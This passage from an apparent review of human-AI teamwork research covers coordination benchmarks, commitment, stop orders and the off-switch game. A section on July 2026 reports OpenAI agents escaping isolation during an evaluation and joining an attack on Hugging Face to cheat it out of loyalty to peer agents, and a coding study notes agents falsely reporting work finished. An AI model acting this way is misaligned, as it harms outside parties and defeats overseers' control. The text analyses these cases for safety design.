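The module did not significantly change the score, but people agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module (p < 0.001), although the effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.34). Their comments suggest that they judged this mainly by whether the agent's actions fit with their own. The agent's share of the work on finished burgers was also about 2 percentage points higher with the module.

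A slow module may have had too little time to affect the score, since a game lasted 500 time steps and the notes changed only six times. In a preliminary test with a program as the partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, but with only ten games each and widely varying scores, the difference could be due to chance. The five-person robot-arm pilot had also found only a slight advantage from adding an estimate of the person's goal.

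Teams did worst when both partners could send messages. To send one, people had to take a hand off the controls and click a button, and nearly all of them sent fewer than one message per game. This result is a good reason not to make Ana chat while she is carrying soup, but it is weak evidence about work in which partners have time to talk.

An agent can also have the right belief about its partner and fail to use it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks in a simulated house, where agents can enter only certain rooms, know different things and can send few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table that another agent can't see but needs to know the bowl is on. Success depends on what the agents do. Afterwards, each agent also answers a question about what another one knows.

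On the harder half of the tasks, the seven models tested, including GPT-5.4, correctly answered an average of 45 percent of the questions about what a partner believes, but none completed any task in all three attempts. That result is partly by design, because the researchers generated these tasks mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard half, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39 percent of its attempts but answered only 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, so knowing what a partner believes is not always easier than completing the task.

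Juneja and colleagues traced 93 percent of the failures they sampled to problems such as withholding information a partner needed or expecting a partner to enter a room it had no access to.

### Two coding agents and one program

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, studied partners who can talk freely but cannot see each other's work. Each of their 652 tasks begins with an existing open-source project and gives two agents one new feature each. For example, one agent changes how a program saves images, while the other adds backups to the same saving process. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of tasks the reference solutions conflict when combined. A task proceeds as follows:

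1. Each agent receives a description of its own feature and a private copy of the project.
2. The agents work at the same time, with up to 100 actions each. They can send each other messages whenever they like.
3. A program merges their changes, and a small language model resolves trivial clashes such as differences in indentation.
4. The merged project has to pass the tests for both features.

In the comparison condition, one agent implements both features. The workload is the same, so if the pair scores lower, the drop comes from dividing the work.

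Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. Across the five models tested, pairs had a success rate 30 percent lower on average than single agents. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks, the agents may have had effort to spare for coordination, and on the hardest tasks, even a single agent usually failed.

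Larger teams did worse still. On a selection of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each additional agent brings another feature that might fail. But if features failed independently and at the same rate as in the two-agent teams, all of them would pass 57 percent of the time with three agents and 47 percent with four, well above the observed rates.

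Sending messages didn't reliably improve success, although some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on it. It did reduce merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4 percent of runs that opened with a plan, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

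Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent learned where its partner would add a set of filters, then wrote its own code as if they would not exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it. |
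| Communication | 26% | An agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply. |

The expectation failures resemble those in *EnactToM*, since the agent had the information but did not act on it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that this may happen because developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent with a private copy of the project can't check anything its partner reports. They have not tested this explanation.

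The duty to inform that comes with a joint persistent goal would not easily prevent the commitment failures. An agent that wrongly believes it has added the check will tell its partner something false while carrying out this duty. A better safeguard is evidence the partner can inspect, such as the changed lines pasted into the message.

Successful pairs sometimes worked this way without being told to. Agents gave their partners something definite to rely on by naming exact line ranges, confirming on both sides who would do what, or offering two complete plans to choose between.

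Part of the loss probably comes from having the agents work on separate copies and combine them at the end. Human programmers can usually look at a colleague's unfinished code, and agents with the same access might make fewer false assumptions. The agents were also paired with other programs, and human partners might have compensated for some of these failures, as they did in Counter Circuit.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so the 25 percent figure does not describe the best current agents. Better programming skill alone would not necessarily close the gap, because it also raises the score of an agent working alone. Among the models tested, the three strongest lost about half of their solo success, while the weaker Qwen models had less solo success to begin with. *EnactToM* included the newer GPT-5.4 and also found frequent coordination failures, but in household tasks with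 different rules.

### Goals that outlast a conversation

These experiments end when the task does, but many projects run for months, and a model that joins halfway through may not know why the team is making its requests. To address this, teams increasingly store goals and plans in files that both people and agents can read.

Molinaro and colleagues propose a permanent *goal layer* that would connect each request to the larger goals behind it in a network called a goal graph. Each goal would have entries for what the person wants, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why it matters and how to achieve it. The "why" entry would link the goal to a broader one, and the "how" entry would link it to smaller steps. The graph would also record whether a goal is still active, how it has changed, and whether the person stated it or the AI inferred it.

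With such a record, the AI might not need to ask Ana which dinner she means. It would link her request for a menu to the wedding she has been planning all week, and would see from the "who else" entry that some guests are vegetarian. Molinaro and colleagues recommend that the AI show this reasoning whenever it significantly affects the result, so that Ana can correct it.

The article acknowledges several obstacles. An AI that infers goals from old documents and messages may explain what someone has done without finding out what they want next. Goals quickly go out of date, but asking people to approve every update would be a burden. An agent may not act on even an accurate record. People also may not adopt goals that an AI writes for them. In one study the article cites, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written ones that were just as relevant and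 better worded. The article argues for building a goal layer but reports no experiment with one.

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after someone stores a goal. They use the term *coordination continuity* for the extent to which partners keep a workable basis for acting together as their work changes. The status of a file can change even if its contents don't. In their example, a team wrote down the purpose of a meeting and had an agent prepare a presentation from it. The goal was current while the agent was working but would be out of date soon after the meeting.

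A goal stored in a file may be current or out of date. Later revisions may have kept or replaced it, and team members may accept or oppose it. An agent that retrieves the file gets this information only if someone has recorded it.

Lindley and colleagues describe long projects as a cycle of building a shared understanding, acting on it, drifting apart and rebuilding it. Suppose Ana and the AI settle on beef for the wedding and store the menu, and the AI starts contacting suppliers. The couple then phone Ana to ask for a vegetarian meal, and she forgets to update the file. The outdated menu causes no problem until the AI is about to order 40 kilos of beef. The researchers call this a *consequential moment*, because the agent is relying on a goal that may be out of date and a mistake would be expensive to undo. Checking with Ana is then worth the interruption, even if it would have been annoying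 an hour earlier.

They developed these ideas from two studies of teams and their own experience:

- A scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions before starting an analysis. One question drew three different answers from three people, so the agent's question exposed a disagreement within the human team.
- Members of a machine-learning team believed that they shared an objective while interpreting it differently. They often didn't notice until the next meeting.
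- The researchers' own workspace held goals, plans and 186 meeting transcripts. Its agents consulted the stored goals first, but these often stayed the same while the team's thinking moved on in discussion.

The cases are good evidence that stored goals can become outdated in ordinary work, but they don't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. One of the cases comes from the researchers' own team. The framework was developed from these cases, so they can't also serve as a test of it, and Lindley and colleagues state that nobody has yet tried it on new projects.

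The closest evidence on whether a goal layer would help comes from context files, which give an agent background information about a project. Lindley and colleagues report that Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2026 that these files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally raise task success. A context file differs from a goal record that people keep up to date, so the finding doesn't settle the question. It does suggest that giving an agent more to read won't necessarily make it a better partner.

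The agent reading the file may change too. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that a developer can update a model, revise its instructions or give it new tools between sessions. Their argument is conceptual, without data on how often such changes disrupt teams. For example, if the restaurant's AI switches to a new model on Wednesday, the menu that Ana approved on Monday will still be on file, but the new model may read "avoid nuts where possible" more loosely than the old one did.

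## Obligations between people and AI partners, and when the AI must let a goal go

Ana's AI can store everything the two of them have agreed about the wedding, but Ana may feel no more obligation to tell it about a menu change than she would feel to tell an appliance. If the AI relies on her to report changes, she needs to feel some obligation to do so, or it will keep ordering the beef from the old menu.

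### When people feel committed

Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, distinguish being committed from feeling committed. In the strict sense, a person is committed once they have given an assurance and the other person has acknowledged it, with both knowing this. Either that has happened or it hasn't. The *sense of commitment* comes in degrees and can arise without any assurance, in situations with two features:

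1. One agent wants an outcome or is already working towards it.
2. A second agent's contribution is crucial to that outcome.

The first agent senses that the second is committed to the extent that it expects the second to contribute for these reasons. The second agent feels committed to the extent that it contributes because it believes the first expects it to. For example, if Carla is running for a lift and Victor is standing beside the button that holds the door, she may expect him to press it and he may feel that he should, although neither has spoken.

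An example adapted from Gilbert shows what can strengthen the feeling. Polly and Pam smoke together every afternoon, until one day Polly doesn't come. Polly will probably feel a stronger need to explain herself if they have been meeting for two or three years rather than two or three weeks. The same is true if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there.

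People can feel obliged to a partner that isn't human. Michael and colleagues describe a man who picks up a ball while tidying and then feels obliged to play because his dog has come bounding over. Ana might likewise feel that she owes an onion to a robot visibly waiting at the pot. Repetition and reliance could strengthen that feeling, but the robot's effort may not, since people may doubt that waiting takes a robot any effort. Ana may also count on the AI without feeling that it can count on her.

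### Promises to a machine

Such a one-sided feeling could make people work less hard for an AI teammate. Winter (2025), in *Performance in Human-AI Teams*, proposes that a missing sense of mutual obligation helps explain why human-AI teams often underperform, especially in competition. In the first experiment, 1,988 people solved arithmetic problems online. Each person competed against a human or an AI, joined a teammate of the same kind to compete against other teams, and then chose whether to delegate both rounds to the teammate.

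In describing the data, Winter mentions that performance dropped in the competitive setting but does not say by how much. Such a drop could have another cause, because someone who expects an AI to be excellent at arithmetic may see little point in trying hard. The delegation choice helps check this, since it shows how much people trust their teammate's ability.

In the second experiment, 214 people counted objects in a laboratory with human and AI teammates. Sometimes their results were independent, and sometimes they depended on each other. If working beside an AI discourages people in general, they should perform worse in both cases, but if they feel no obligation to the AI, they should perform worse only when it depends on them. Overconfidence in the AI could also lower performance only when the results depend on each other, so the experiment narrows the possible explanations but doesn't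 isolate the effect of commitment.

Games with promises test obligation more directly. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play such games with other people or with language-model agents. Players got a new partner every round, knew whether that partner was human, and exchanged messages twice before choosing.

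Each agent had one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, and the selfish one aimed to help itself. The fair agent balanced its partner's interests with its own, giving its own slightly more weight. People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other people, and significantly less with the other two.

| Partner | Agreements to cooperate that the partner broke | Agreements that people broke | People's guess at how often others cooperated |
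|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 45.2% | 45.2% | 37.2% |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 53.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | 22.4% |

The cooperative agent kept all its promises, but people broke their promises to it more than two thirds of the time. Even the fair agent had more promises broken to it than a person did, though it also reached more agreements, which partly made up for this. The last column may explain the fair agent's success, since people's beliefs about how others behaved best predicted their own cooperation.

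Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. By their fitted curve, cooperation rises from about 32 percent with an agent that never breaks a promise to about 38 percent with one that breaks 18 percent of them, then falls. This is a poor reason to build an AI that sometimes lies, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how often agents broke promises, and the personas also differed in what they said. The study lacked a comparison with an agent that argues for fair treatment and always keeps its word.

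People behave quite differently when they expect to meet a partner again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated games with the language model GPT-5.2 or another person. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned none. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another round with the same partner.

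Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 percent. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although the gap was no longer reliable in the last three games. Players kept promises of conditional cooperation in 94 to 98 percent of cases, counting promises by both people and the AI.

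Self-interest can explain much of this cooperation. Against a partner that responds to one defection by defecting for the rest of the game, a player who always cooperates expects 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points, while one who defects from the start expects 37 + 17 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 105. Wang and colleagues' players had no future dealings with their partner, but they still kept 43 percent of their agreements with the fair agent, compared with 55 percent of their agreements with people. That is better evidence of something like obligation, though a weaker one than people felt towards each other.

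People also seemed to treat the two kinds of partner differently over time. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that 40 percent of people reciprocated a human partner's moves, whereas none reciprocated the AI's. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are uncertain because the strategies look identical until someone defects. Still, treating an AI as dependable is different from holding it to its word, and someone who never reacts to a breach is treating the AI as they might treat a reliable appliance.

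### Can an AI be a party to a commitment?

Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that an AI cannot share an intention with anyone. They start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why without observing themselves, and so can answer someone who asks "Why?" Not everyone in a group needs to know the whole answer. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm can defer to the captain, who knows where the ship is going.

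Zhang and Varshney argue that such deference works because captain and sailor belong to a shared world in which people give and challenge reasons. Each must also recognise the other as a conscious subject. A playwright who replaces an actor with an AI that reads the lines can still stage the play, but no longer has a partner in it. Zhang and Varshney hold that a better model of human minds would not help, because it would only simulate this recognition.

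Much of the argument rests on the premises that AI systems lack consciousness and that giving reasons requires it. A language model can explain why it chose beef and change the order if someone objects. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons. Someone who thinks a reason is whatever can guide and correct a shared plan would say that giving reasons requires nothing more.

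Bratman's account allows for that second view, and some evidence from children supports it. The three-year-olds who agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet behaved in some ways like committed partners. But in a study that Michael and colleagues describe, only children of about nine and a half judged a boy naughtier for missing a swimming trip if he had promised to come. So it seems possible to act as a committed partner before fully understanding what a promise is.

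A commitment can work whether or not both partners can be wronged. If Ana cancels the dinner without telling the AI, she has wronged it only if it is the kind of thing that can have a complaint. If the AI drops the beef order without telling Ana, she certainly has a complaint, but rebuking the AI achieves little unless that changes what it does next. The AI cannot refund her money, so a person or company has to be responsible for the promise.

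People make a similar distinction when they judge AI agents. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the fair agent about as high as a human on *agency*, the ability to act and take responsibility, but lower on *experience*, the ability to feel. For coordination, reliable functional commitment seems to be enough. Ana needs the AI to keep going, help her and warn her, and she can check whether it does. She also needs to know which person to call when it doesn't.

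### Writing the stop order into the goal

Under Gilbert's rule, neither partner may normally leave a joint commitment without the other's agreement. If the rule applied to an AI, Ana would need the AI's consent to cancel the beef. That is unacceptable even if the AI is right about the menu, because people must be able to correct a system whose mistakes they may not have foreseen.

In Gilbert's account, partners can have an understanding that one of them may withdraw, and an AI partnership can start with that understanding. Ana may change or end the goal at any time. The AI may stop on its own only for specified reasons, such as finding the task impossible or forbidden, and it must tell her. Ana thus keeps the protection that commitment gives her against a partner quitting without telling her.

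A joint persistent goal already has a place for such a condition in q, the partners' reason for wanting the goal. A designer can make q include "nobody with authority has called this off", so that the AI keeps working only while

the goal is unachieved AND still possible AND not called off

When a stop order arrives, the AI should do the following in order:

1. Stop working towards the goal.
2. Put anything dangerous into a safe state, and otherwise leave finished steps as they are.
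3. Tell any other agents that the goal has ended.
4. Report to Ana what it has done and what remains undone.

The sequence matters because a careless programmer might think the duty to inform requires the AI to keep ordering until everybody has confirmed the news. Once the AI stops ordering, its only remaining duty is to tell the others.

The second step needs some judgement. If the AI has ordered 20 of the 40 kilos, cancelling them may seem to fit the spirit of the instruction to stop, but Ana may only have wanted to check a price. But a robot holding one end of a table shouldn't just let go. The designer has to decide in advance how the AI should stop safely in each kind of work.

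Ordinary teamwork rules, such as STEAM's rule for replacing a lost member, can also undo a stop order. If Ana stopped one of several purchasing agents, the others could treat it as lost and assign its purchase to another agent. A stop order therefore has to apply to the goal, not just to the agent that received it. Agents should also share the stop order without applying STEAM's usual test of whether news is worth a message.

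### Why an uncertain AI would accept a stop

A stop condition is a rule imposed on the AI. An assistance game can also give the AI a reason of its own to let Ana intervene, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Let U be the value to Ana of an action the AI is considering, with 0 for being switched off. The AI doesn't know U. If it waits, Ana will allow the action when U is positive and switch the AI off when it is negative. On average, waiting is therefore worth

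E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the AI can do alone, by either acting or switching itself off. Waiting is never worse than this, and it is better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the beef order is worth 10 to Ana if the menu is current and −30 if it is out of date. If the AI is 80 percent sure the menu is current, ordering at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because Ana will stop the order if the menu is out of date. In the last column of the table, Ana sometimes makes the wrong choice, and she is as likely to stop a good order as to let a bad one through.

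| AI's confidence in the menu | Value of ordering at once | Value of waiting, if Ana never errs | Ana's error rate above which the AI prefers to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The argument assumes that the AI cares about Ana's objective and is uncertain about it. It also assumes that Ana knows what she wants, understands what the AI is about to do and has time to intervene, and that waiting has no downside. If asking her meant losing 1 point, an AI that was 99 percent sure would just place the order.

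An agent trained on a fixed task reward doesn't meet the first assumption. If every soup earns 20 points, the agent can only lose points by being switched off before it serves one. An assistance-game AI may also fail if its list of possible goals omits the real one, because it could become certain of a wrong goal and would then have no reason to defer to Ana when she most needed to stop it.

A stop condition doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of U, so it should still apply when that estimate is badly wrong. Uncertainty is useful earlier because it can lead the AI to check the menu before Ana notices a problem. A designer has good reason to use both.

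### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for the company's own models. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, models may not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals, or hide their reasoning from reviewers. Absolute constraints come first, followed by the policies of the operator (the business using the model) and then the user's preferences.

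The draft also ranks control above finishing the job. A model that can complete a task only by breaking a rule must fail the task, and Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI* adds that it may not widen the task beyond what people have authorised. If Ana's usual supplier ran out of beef, her AI could not sign a contract with a new one unless she had authorised it to.

The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that any violation of the code counts as a failure. How developers turn this rule into training will matter. Suppose a model earns 20 points for a finished task and 0 for either an honest failure or a detected violation. If half of all violations go unnoticed, breaking the rule to finish the task earns 10 points on average, while stopping earns none. The penalty for a detected violation would have to exceed 20 points before honest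 failure scored better.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes the planned evaluations, which begin with 15 basic behaviours. In one scenario, a model must stop a file transfer but not undo the completed steps on its own initiative, much like the half-placed beef order. Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours it wants can conflict.

The draft states that Microsoft's models are not conscious and rejects welfare or rights for them, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says the company is "deeply uncertain" about their moral status. The case for a stop rule doesn't depend on whether AI models have moral status, because a manager can cancel a project without wronging the people working on it, even though those people have moral status.

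So far the code is a statement of intent. Microsoft had not used the code in training when it opened a six-week consultation, and planned to revise it late in the year to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Among other questions, Microsoft asked the public what changes when several agents are involved.

### Who belongs to the "we"

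An AI whose teammates are other AIs can faithfully follow the team's goal and still work against the people responsible for it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat the evaluation, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

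In some respects these agents cooperated well with one another. They had conventions for asking one another to hold off and for vetoing a plan, and they often followed them. Some risked failing their own task to gain information for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, observes that they didn't free ride. Designers want these qualities in a partner, but here the agents were cooperating within a group that had left out the people in charge.

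The agents' behaviour doesn't reveal why they were so loyal. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have treated each other's requests as instructions, and that earlier training to collaborate could have contributed. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the public evidence cannot show whether the agents valued the group for its own sake or helped it as a means to something else. An agent that valued the group for its own sake might keep helping the others after a person had cancelled its task, whereas one that helped as a means should lose interest once the others no longer serve its goal.

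Perrault and Wilder tried to separate these motives in a simulation where models earned credits to pay their own running costs. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to a model described as its "continuation", but almost never did so when an otherwise identical description called the model a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 made sacrifices for nearly every other model. Its choices changed little when it was told that future partners would see them, so it probably wasn't protecting its reputation.

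The results are so sensitive to a single word that they are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, as Perrault and Wilder caution. The simulation also included no person whose instructions conflicted with another model's interests, which is the conflict that matters most for a stop order.

Inferring a joint goal from everyone's behaviour could make this problem worse. Suppose Ana is working in her own kitchen with four AI assistants that use the Imagined We model. She heads for the left pot and all four of them head for the right. If each move has a probability of 0.6 under the goal it fits and 0.2 under the other, the moves favour the right pot by 3⁴ to 3, or 27 to 1. Starting from even odds, every AI would be 96 percent sure after one step that "we" want the right pot, because the assistants' four moves outweigh Ana's one.

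A designer can prevent this by separating the people who set the goal from the agents who carry it out. The AIs would treat Ana's words and actions as evidence of what the goal is, and one another's movements only as evidence of who is doing which part. Promises between AIs would carry the same stop condition as the goal they serve, so a single order from Ana would end all of them. Ana must also be able to see what the AIs arrange among themselves. InfoCom reports that Microsoft's draft forbids its models to communicate with other agents in ways that people cannot understand.

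The people in charge may also disagree with each other. If Ana tells the AI to stop and the restaurant's manager tells it to carry on, ranking operators above users would favour the manager. For a large order of beef, halting until the two had talked would be more cautious, since a late order usually does less damage than a wrong one. But if a pan of oil is already on the heat, the AI should make the pan safe before it waits for them to agree.

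## How to test whether tracking joint goals improves coordination

Ana can easily check whether her AI stops when she tells it to, but it is harder to find out whether keeping a record of their joint goal makes it a better partner. Agents that keep such a record usually also differ in other ways from the agents they are compared with. The Imagined We hunters, for example, were trained differently. A convincing experiment would change the joint goal and keep everything else the same.

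### Removing only the joint goal

Suppose Ana's AI stores the pair's current goal ("three onion soups"), what each has agreed to do ("Ana brings onions, the AI serves") and whether each knows about the other's part. A planner uses this record and the current state of the kitchen to choose the AI's next action. A researcher could compare four versions of the AI. This set of controls is a new proposal, not an established protocol.

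| Version | What the planner receives | What it would mean if it did as well as the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The true record | (comparison standard) |
| Removed | A blank record of the same length | The record adds nothing |
| Scrambled | A record from another pair's game | The planner ignores what the record contains |
| Partner model only | A forecast of Ana's next actions, without goals or agreements | Predicting the partner is enough |

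All four versions need the same planner, model size, training budget and way of sending messages. The version without the record and the partner-model version should each train from scratch with the input they will have in the test. If a researcher instead blanked the record of a trained agent, the agent might fail because it had never seen a blank record, even though an agent trained without a record would have done well.

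The scrambled version is the full version with a wrong record, which the researcher supplies only during the test. This shows whether the planner uses the record's contents. If the scrambled version does badly, that doesn't show how much the true record helps, because a false record can do harm.

The partner-model version is the strongest baseline because it can predict that Ana will take an onion to the left pot and plan around her. But it doesn't record that she is counting on the AI to serve, so it has no stored reason to warn her before doing something else. The researcher should specify in advance what the partner model tracks, because one that also tracked what Ana was counting on would contain most of a commitment record.

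Published tests only partly address whether tracking joint goals improves coordination. In Zhang and colleagues' burger game, switching off the theory-of-mind module also removed its notes from the agent's instructions, so a change in score would not have shown that the contents of the notes mattered. Giving the agent notes about a different player would have tested whether the contents mattered.

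In the CECP study, Zhang and colleagues found that their agent coordinated less well without its prediction component. They tested this reduced agent only with other programs as partners, so it is unclear whether the component helps human partners.

### Changing the stored goal

An AI can keep a record of joint goals and commitments but ignore it when choosing what to do. To check this directly, a researcher can change the record during a game, leave the kitchen as it is, and see whether the AI's behaviour changes to match. If the researcher changes "onion soup" to "tomato soup", the AI should fetch tomatoes. If they change "the AI is getting the dish" to "Ana is getting the dish", the AI should leave the dish to her. Changing an irrelevant detail in the record, such as the colour of the plates, should not affect the AI's behaviour.

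Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, carried out a similar check inside a language model that writes code. They gave it lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking for palindromes. Just before the model began a task, they copied the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text. They then inserted this output while the model was continuing a different program in another language. In up to 96 percent of cases, the model wrote code for at least part of the original task in the new language.

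The same 122 attention heads were enough for the model to do the next job. It could usually still do it when the researchers stopped nearly all the other heads in the upper part of the model from reading about that job. But it could also usually do the job when they blocked only those 122, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250.

An AI partner might have the joint goal in its record, in its chat with Ana and on the order screen. Deleting only the record might then make no difference, even if the AI used the goal all the time. To test the goal's effect, the researcher would have to remove or change every copy.

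A failed edit can be just as misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a model's internal activity as if its goal or its own position in a grid had moved. Altering one layer at a time never changed the model's next action in 456 runs, while altering all the layers always did. The model's action also stayed the same in 144 control runs where the best action did not change.

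Detecting a goal inside an agent is weaker evidence that the goal guides its actions than changing the goal and seeing its actions change. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model fetch a key to open a door. Before the model began reasoning, a simple classifier could detect with 100 percent accuracy, from the model's internal activity, whether it had the key. Yet targeted edits to such activity gave the researchers little control over the model's moves. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision gave them much more.

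A researcher who changes a language model's plan late in its reasoning may see no effect because the model has already chosen its action. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions in which the model explicitly stated its choice in its reasoning. In almost all of them, it had settled on the action earlier, typically about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) before stating it.

The AI's model of its partner needs a separate test. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), researchers changed what a model had inferred about an agent's desires or beliefs, then had the model predict the agent's new goal. For comparison, they gave a simulated agent the same changed desires or beliefs. The goal this agent would pursue was among the model's top five predictions in 33 to 47 percent of cases. That is well above chance, so the edits had a real effect, but the predictions were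 still often wrong.

### When speed looks like cooperation

Tracking a joint goal takes computing time, so an agent that does it may also act more slowly. *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, by Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, shows that speed alone can change how people and an AI divide their work.

Two studies used the same Overcooked policy, trained by self-play. In the first, the AI acted at its native speed of one action per frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals taken from recordings of human players. Everyone played 20 rounds, and both studies used the same 62 pairs of people as a baseline.

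| Result | Native speed | Human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis, each paired with the AI | 91 | 85 |
| Human-AI score divided by the better of the all-human and all-AI scores | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work between partners (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Division of work | People did more of every job | The AI concentrated on onions, people on plating and delivery |

Slowing the AI also slowed the all-AI teams in the comparison, so the rise in the ratio from 0.13 to 0.75 does not show that human-AI teams improved. For example, if a human-AI team serves 3 soups and a pair of fast AIs serves 23, the ratio is 0.13. If the slower AIs serve only 4 and the human-AI team still serves 3, the ratio is 0.75. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance.

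The division of work is better evidence. It was more even when the AI moved at human speed, and the difference was fairly large (Cohen's d = 0.73). But the two studies recruited separate groups, and the researchers excluded 10 of 101 people from the first and 24 of 109 from the second. One reason for exclusion was not doing the main kitchen jobs, and the AI's speed could affect whether people did them. The AI had also trained only with partners as fast as itself, so the fast version had not trained with partners as slow as people.

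If a joint-goal agent paused to update its record, people might find it easier to work with just because it was slower. All versions in a comparison should therefore act on the same schedule, with delays long enough for the slowest version to finish its calculations.

### What to measure

No single measure captures coordination, and each can make a poor partner look good or a good one look poor.

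| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | How much the team achieved | People may make up for a poor partner |
| Idle time | How long a partner stands still | Waiting for someone can be cooperative |
| Constructive interdependence | Whether partners use each other's work | Working separately may be faster |
| Recovery after a goal change | How quickly the AI follows the new goal | A lucky guess looks like a quick recovery |
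| Unannounced abandonment | Whether the AI leaves its partner relying on a dead plan | An AI that never changes its plan gets a perfect result |

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such games in a web browser, reports that people playing Overcooked with an AI tended to take over delivering the dishes and leave the onions to the AI. The team's performance stayed about the same, so only a count of who did each task revealed the change.

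*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) offers two measures of how well a robot recovers when a person changes goals. One counts the steps until the robot first guesses the new goal. The other, which is less sensitive to luck, records how far into the task the robot makes its last wrong guess. In a trial with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. An earlier Bayesian method did not recognise the change until the final step.

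Both measures require the agent to output a goal, which an ordinary trained policy doesn't do. A researcher could instead record when the AI last adds an ingredient for the old order, since every version's actions are visible.

Unannounced abandonment also needs a definition. One proposal is to count it whenever the AI could work towards the joint goal but, for 30 time steps, neither does so nor sends a message. The resulting harm is the number of steps for which Ana keeps working on a plan that needed the AI. These *wasted steps* are a better main measure than the number of messages, because an AI could send constant warnings that don't help her.

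### Two questionnaires about working together

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires about the cooperation itself. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Each questionnaire also has a version for human partners.

People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate a partner's conduct in a single stretch of work. Its developers took eight qualities of a good partner from earlier research, including reliability and openness to guidance, and turned them into 15 statements, such as that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". They later dropped a statement about whether the agent could realise that the partners had different approaches, because it fitted poorly with the rest and people felt unsure how to answer it. Researchers studying joint goals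 might still want to ask about this ability separately.

The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether working together felt like being a team. It has three statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the person's own contribution and three about the partner's.

The researchers tested the questionnaires with 409 people in three studies:

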